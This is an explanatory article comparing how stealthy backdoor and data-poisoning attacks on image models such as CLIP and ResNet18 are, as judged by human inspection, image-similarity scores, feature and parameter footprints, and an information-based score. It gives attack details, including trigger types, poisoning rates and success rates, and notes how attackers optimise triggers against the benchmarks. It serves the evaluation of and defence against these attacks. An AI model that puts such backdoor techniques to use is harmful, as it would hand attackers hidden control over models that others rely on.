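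In an earlier experiment, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) used a trigger that anyone could see. The experiment trained a version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, on about 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Carlini and Terzis added a checkerboard patch to the top left corner of one picture in every 10,000 and replaced its caption with one for the target class. The attack succeeded half the time. They say that developers train such models on web data that no person has reviewed. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors, but it isn't meant as a security measure.

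An inspector would need to view only about 30,000 of the 3 million pictures, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the patches. At the pace of the participants in *Hide and Seek*, who took 66 seconds to view 20 single pictures, that is about 27 hours of work, which is feasible for a company training a large model. Recognising the patch as an attack is harder, because one odd square among 30,000 web pictures could pass for a logo. At that study's false-alarm rate of 12.5%, the inspector would also flag some 3,700 clean pictures. According to Carlini and colleagues, some attacks need only a tenth as many poisoned images, which would require a sample ten times larger.

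These positions conflict less than they appear to, since Turner and colleagues worked with 50,000 labelled pictures and Carlini and colleagues with hundreds of millions. A filter could make human review practical even for a large dataset, but only if the poisoned images have something it can detect. The filter Turner and colleagues tried detects wrong labels. For poisoned images with correct labels, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends other tools, such as audits of the model's internal representations. If one of those tools flags a correctly labelled picture for human review, the trigger is the main thing left for the reviewer to notice.

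The images a model receives in use may get even less attention. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack, strengthens its trigger at this stage, for example threefold, on the grounds that these images often arrive in real time and need an immediate answer, as in a self-driving car. That reasoning doesn't apply to every attack, since a sticker on a stop sign is in public view. Researchers still test triggers on people, as Xiang and colleagues did in 2026.

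### Footprints in three places

Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image and in the model's features and parameters. They used four datasets of images 32 to 80 pixels wide. Nine attacks ran at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3% of the training images. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained model and needs no training images, so it had one configuration per dataset. That makes $9\times4\times2+4=76$ configurations, all using ResNet18.

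For the input, they computed ten scores that compare triggered images with their originals, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and three $L_p$ norms.

The feature measures show whether triggered or poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in the last hidden layer. One of them, the silhouette score, compares how close each image lies to its own group and to the other group. It can mislead when the poisoned images split into several clusters according to what they originally showed, as WaNet's do. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a measure that takes one original class $p$ at a time:

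$$\mathrm{DBI}_{t,p}=\frac{S(B_t)+S(P_p)}{M(B_t,P_p)}$$

Here $B_t$ is the group of clean images from the target class $t$, and $P_p$ is the group of poisoned images originally from class $p$. $S$ is the average distance of a group's members from its centre, and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. A high value means that the groups overlap, so the backdoor is harder to find this way. The final measure, CDBI, averages this value over the original classes.

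The parameter measures show whether a few of the network's channels carry the backdoor. UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a small change, and TAC is the amount by which the trigger changes a channel's response. A highly sensitive channel may have nothing to do with the trigger, while one that responds to the trigger may barely affect the answer. A third measure, TUP, combines the two for each channel $j$:

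$$\mathrm{TUP}_j=\frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\times\mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

The denominator comes from a clean model that receives the same triggered images. It accounts for the disturbance that a large change to a picture will cause in any network.

Tajalli and colleagues summarised each attack by converting its measurements into percentiles within each dataset and averaging them. A value of 0 means the smallest footprint.

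| Attack | Trigger | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | reduced colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
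| Adap-Blend | blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

No attack leaves the smallest trace in more than one column. BppAttack changes the image least but leaves large traces inside the model. Adap-Patch leaves the smallest trace in the features and Grond in the parameters, as each was designed to do.

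A small internal footprint may also mean that the model never properly learned the backdoor. The configuration with the smallest feature footprint, an Adap-Patch model, had an attack success rate of only 41.6%. When Tajalli and colleagues left out configurations below 60%, the same three attacks still came first, but Adap-Patch had only two configurations left. At a limit of 80%, Adap-Patch and Grond had one configuration left each. The researchers retrained both models 14 times. Each attack kept its lead on two measures, but on a third its values overlapped with other attacks' values.

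The internal measures are also less repeatable than image scores. Retraining four attacks with different random seeds changed UCLC and TAC by about 17%, and the UCLC ranking of the attacks in one run barely predicted their ranking in the next. Retraining does not change PSNR as long as the trigger is fixed.

### Disagreements between image scores

Even in the image, the ranking depends on the choice of score. Tajalli and colleagues report these values for CIFAR-10:

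| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 31.5 | 0.978 |
| BadNets | 25.8 | 0.956 |
| DFBA | 25.3 | 0.992 |
| Narcissus, training images | 24.2 | 0.818 |
| Narcissus, images in use | 14.9 | 0.532 |

Images with WaNet's trigger are closer to the originals than images with DFBA's by PSNR, but further by SSIM. DFBA's trigger is a small patch that changes some pixel values by more than 80% of the full range. Participants in *Hide and Seek* found a square patch far more often than WaNet's warp, so PSNR's ranking is probably correct here. That is partly luck, because the ranking reverses on Tiny ImageNet. DFBA's patch stays the same size when the image gets larger, and its PSNR rises to 31.3 dB, while WaNet's is 26.6 dB.

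Combining ten scores doesn't solve this problem, because several of them average over the whole picture and so all tend to underrate small patches. In the combined input ranking, DFBA's patch has a smaller footprint than WaNet's warp, and the BadNets patch comes close behind. Tajalli and colleagues describe the input scores as imperfect proxies for human perception. They tested no human observers, so their study can show that the scores conflict but can't show which one matches human perception.

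The two Narcissus rows describe the same attack, but their PSNR values differ by 9.3 dB. This is close to the drop of $20\log_{10}3$, or 9.5 dB, that comes from tripling every pixel change. Adap-Patch has a similar gap, with 28.7 dB in training and 18.2 dB in use.

### How far the three footprints agree

If stealthiness were a single property, an attack with a small footprint in one place would tend to have small footprints in the others. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with rank correlations between all pairs of measures, after reversing some measures so that a larger value always meant a larger footprint. The first column of numbers gives the average correlation across the four datasets. The second gives the correlation when all 76 configurations are treated as one sample, and the intervals are for this second column.

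| Measures compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameters with parameters | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with parameters | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

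The input scores mostly agree with one another, partly because some, such as squared error and PSNR, are near duplicates. $L_\infty$ is the main exception because it ranks patches and faint patterns differently from the other scores.

An attack's image scores barely predict how well its features blend in. They correlate slightly negatively with the parameter measures, which Tajalli and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in which attacks that change the image less tend to leave more conspicuous traces in the parameters. The intervals are too wide to establish this, because configurations of the same attack share a trigger, so the researchers resampled whole attacks, and there are only ten. Both average correlations between input and internal measures could be zero. The data do rule out close agreement between different kinds of measures. Correlations average 0.50 higher between measures of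 the same kind than between measures of different kinds, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62. The gap shrinks to 0.35 without the measures derived from other measures, but remains clearly above zero.

One pair is clearly negatively correlated even with this resampling. Attacks with a small $L_1$ norm, the sum of all pixel changes, tend to have a high TUP. The formula for TUP may cause some of this, because a trigger that changes many pixels also disturbs the clean model, which raises the denominator.

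The trade-off may not apply to visibility. BadNets and DFBA have small input footprints and large internal ones, which contributes to the negative correlation. But both use patches, which people find easily. If human detection rates replaced the image scores, these two attacks would probably move to the visible end of the ranking, and the trade-off could disappear. Showing the ten triggers to observers would test this.

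### The Stealth Score

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, propose a score that measures how differently a network processes the target class and the other classes during training. The score does not depend on how the picture looks.

The score uses mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

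$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is zero if the input picture $X$ and the response $T$ of the last hidden layer are independent. $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ is the mutual information between that response and the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. According to the information-bottleneck theory of learning, a network should keep what it needs for the answer and discard the rest of the picture. During training, $I(X;T)$ typically rises while the network picks up details, then falls as it discards those it doesn't need.

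An ordinary network gives each picture its own exact response, so $I(X;T)$ would depend only on the number of pictures, whatever the network had learned. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the responses during training, which makes nearby responses harder to tell apart. They train another network to estimate the mutual information.

They take these measurements at several points $e$ in training, for three groups $k$: the clean images of the target class, the poisoned images, and a mixture of both. For each group, $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between its value and the average for the clean classes, after rescaling. The score averages these differences:

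$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}||\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\left(\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)}+\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of points in training and $|\mathcal{K}|$ is 3. A lower score means a stealthier attack. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The exception is LC, the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, which altered 25% of the target class.

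| Attack | Difference in $I(X;T)$ | Difference in $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| WaNet | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 |
| Blend | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| LC | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 |
| FTrojan | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.550 |

BadNets, which uses a clearly visible patch, gets the best score. FTrojan gets the worst, although it hides its trigger in selected frequencies of the image, with a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of 1.00. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to trade visual stealth against stealth inside the model. They suggest that the network learns a conspicuous patch quickly and integrates it "seamlessly", whereas a diffuse trigger disturbs the features more.

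The evidence for a general trade-off comes mostly from those two attacks. WaNet's warp is much harder to see than a blended picture, yet it scores better than Blend, the opposite of what a trade-off would produce. BadNets' lead comes entirely from the second difference, because WaNet does better on the first. LC beats BadNets at a lower poisoning rate (0.465 against 0.480) and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers (0.493 against 0.532), although the comparison is imperfect because LC alters a different share of the images.

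### Opposite verdicts on BadNets

The two studies have four attacks in common but rank them in nearly opposite orders. The table compares the CIFAR-10 Stealth Scores with the average percentiles from Tajalli and colleagues. In every column, a lower number means a stealthier attack.

| Attack | Stealth Score | Feature footprint | Parameter footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
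| WaNet | 0.400 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.444 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.474 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

BadNets is the stealthiest of the four by the Stealth Score and the least stealthy by its features. The rank correlation between those two columns is −0.8. Four attacks are too few for a firm conclusion. The studies also used different poisoning rates and trained their networks differently, and one study trained with added noise.

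The disagreement probably also has a deeper cause. Mutual information doesn't depend on where the poisoned images lie among the features, so two groups of images can carry the same amount of information and still be far apart. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' plots of the last hidden layer, the images poisoned by BadNets form their own cluster early in training and remain apart. The images poisoned by LC gradually merge with the target class, although LC has the second-worst score in the table. "Well integrated" therefore means something different in each study. Software that looks for separate clusters might expose BadNets when software that compares amounts of information misses it.

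Neither set of measurements shows directly what a defender would find. Computing the Stealth Score requires knowing which images are poisoned. Of Tajalli and colleagues' internal measures, only UCLC can be computed from the model alone. They also compared the footprints with the results of ten defences on two datasets. The measures were most informative about defences that look for the same kind of trace, and none predicted the results of every defence. Automatic detection may matter more than human inspection for a large dataset, but a single score couldn't represent all automatic detection methods either.

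### Should there be a single score?

Tajalli and colleagues recommend against settling on one number. Which attack is stealthiest depends on the measure, so any combined score would hide a choice about how much weight to give each footprint. They also warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising against it. This already happens with measures of the image, since IU and DSBA train their triggers on the scores they later report. It also happens with measures of the model's internals. Grond's training limits the sensitivity of individual channels, and Grond then does well on a measure of channel sensitivity.

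One proposed alternative to a single standard metric is a varied set of measures that other researchers can extend. Researchers would report the threat model, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate, and say whether a claim of stealth refers to the input, the features or the parameters. A claim of broad stealthiness would need at least one measure for each. This makes selective reporting harder, but attacks can still be optimised for the chosen measures, as DSBA's training used all five of the scores in its final comparison. Reporting several image scores together also doesn't make them reliable if they all underrate the visibility of small patches.

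These are good reasons not to use one score for stealthiness as a whole, but visibility still needs to be measured separately. A claim that people can't see a trigger is about people, so the size of the footprint in the parameters is not evidence for or against it. The claim may matter little for an attack on billions of unchecked web pictures and a great deal for a sticker on a road sign.

Gaming is also less of a concern for tests with observers than for image scores. An attacker who optimises against SSIM may find changes that people notice but SSIM doesn't detect. If the attacker instead adjusts a trigger until observers can't find it, the claim of invisibility is true for people like them under those conditions. The attacker could still choose conditions that make the trigger hard to spot, such as tiny pictures or a few seconds of viewing, so the result means little unless the author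 reports those conditions.
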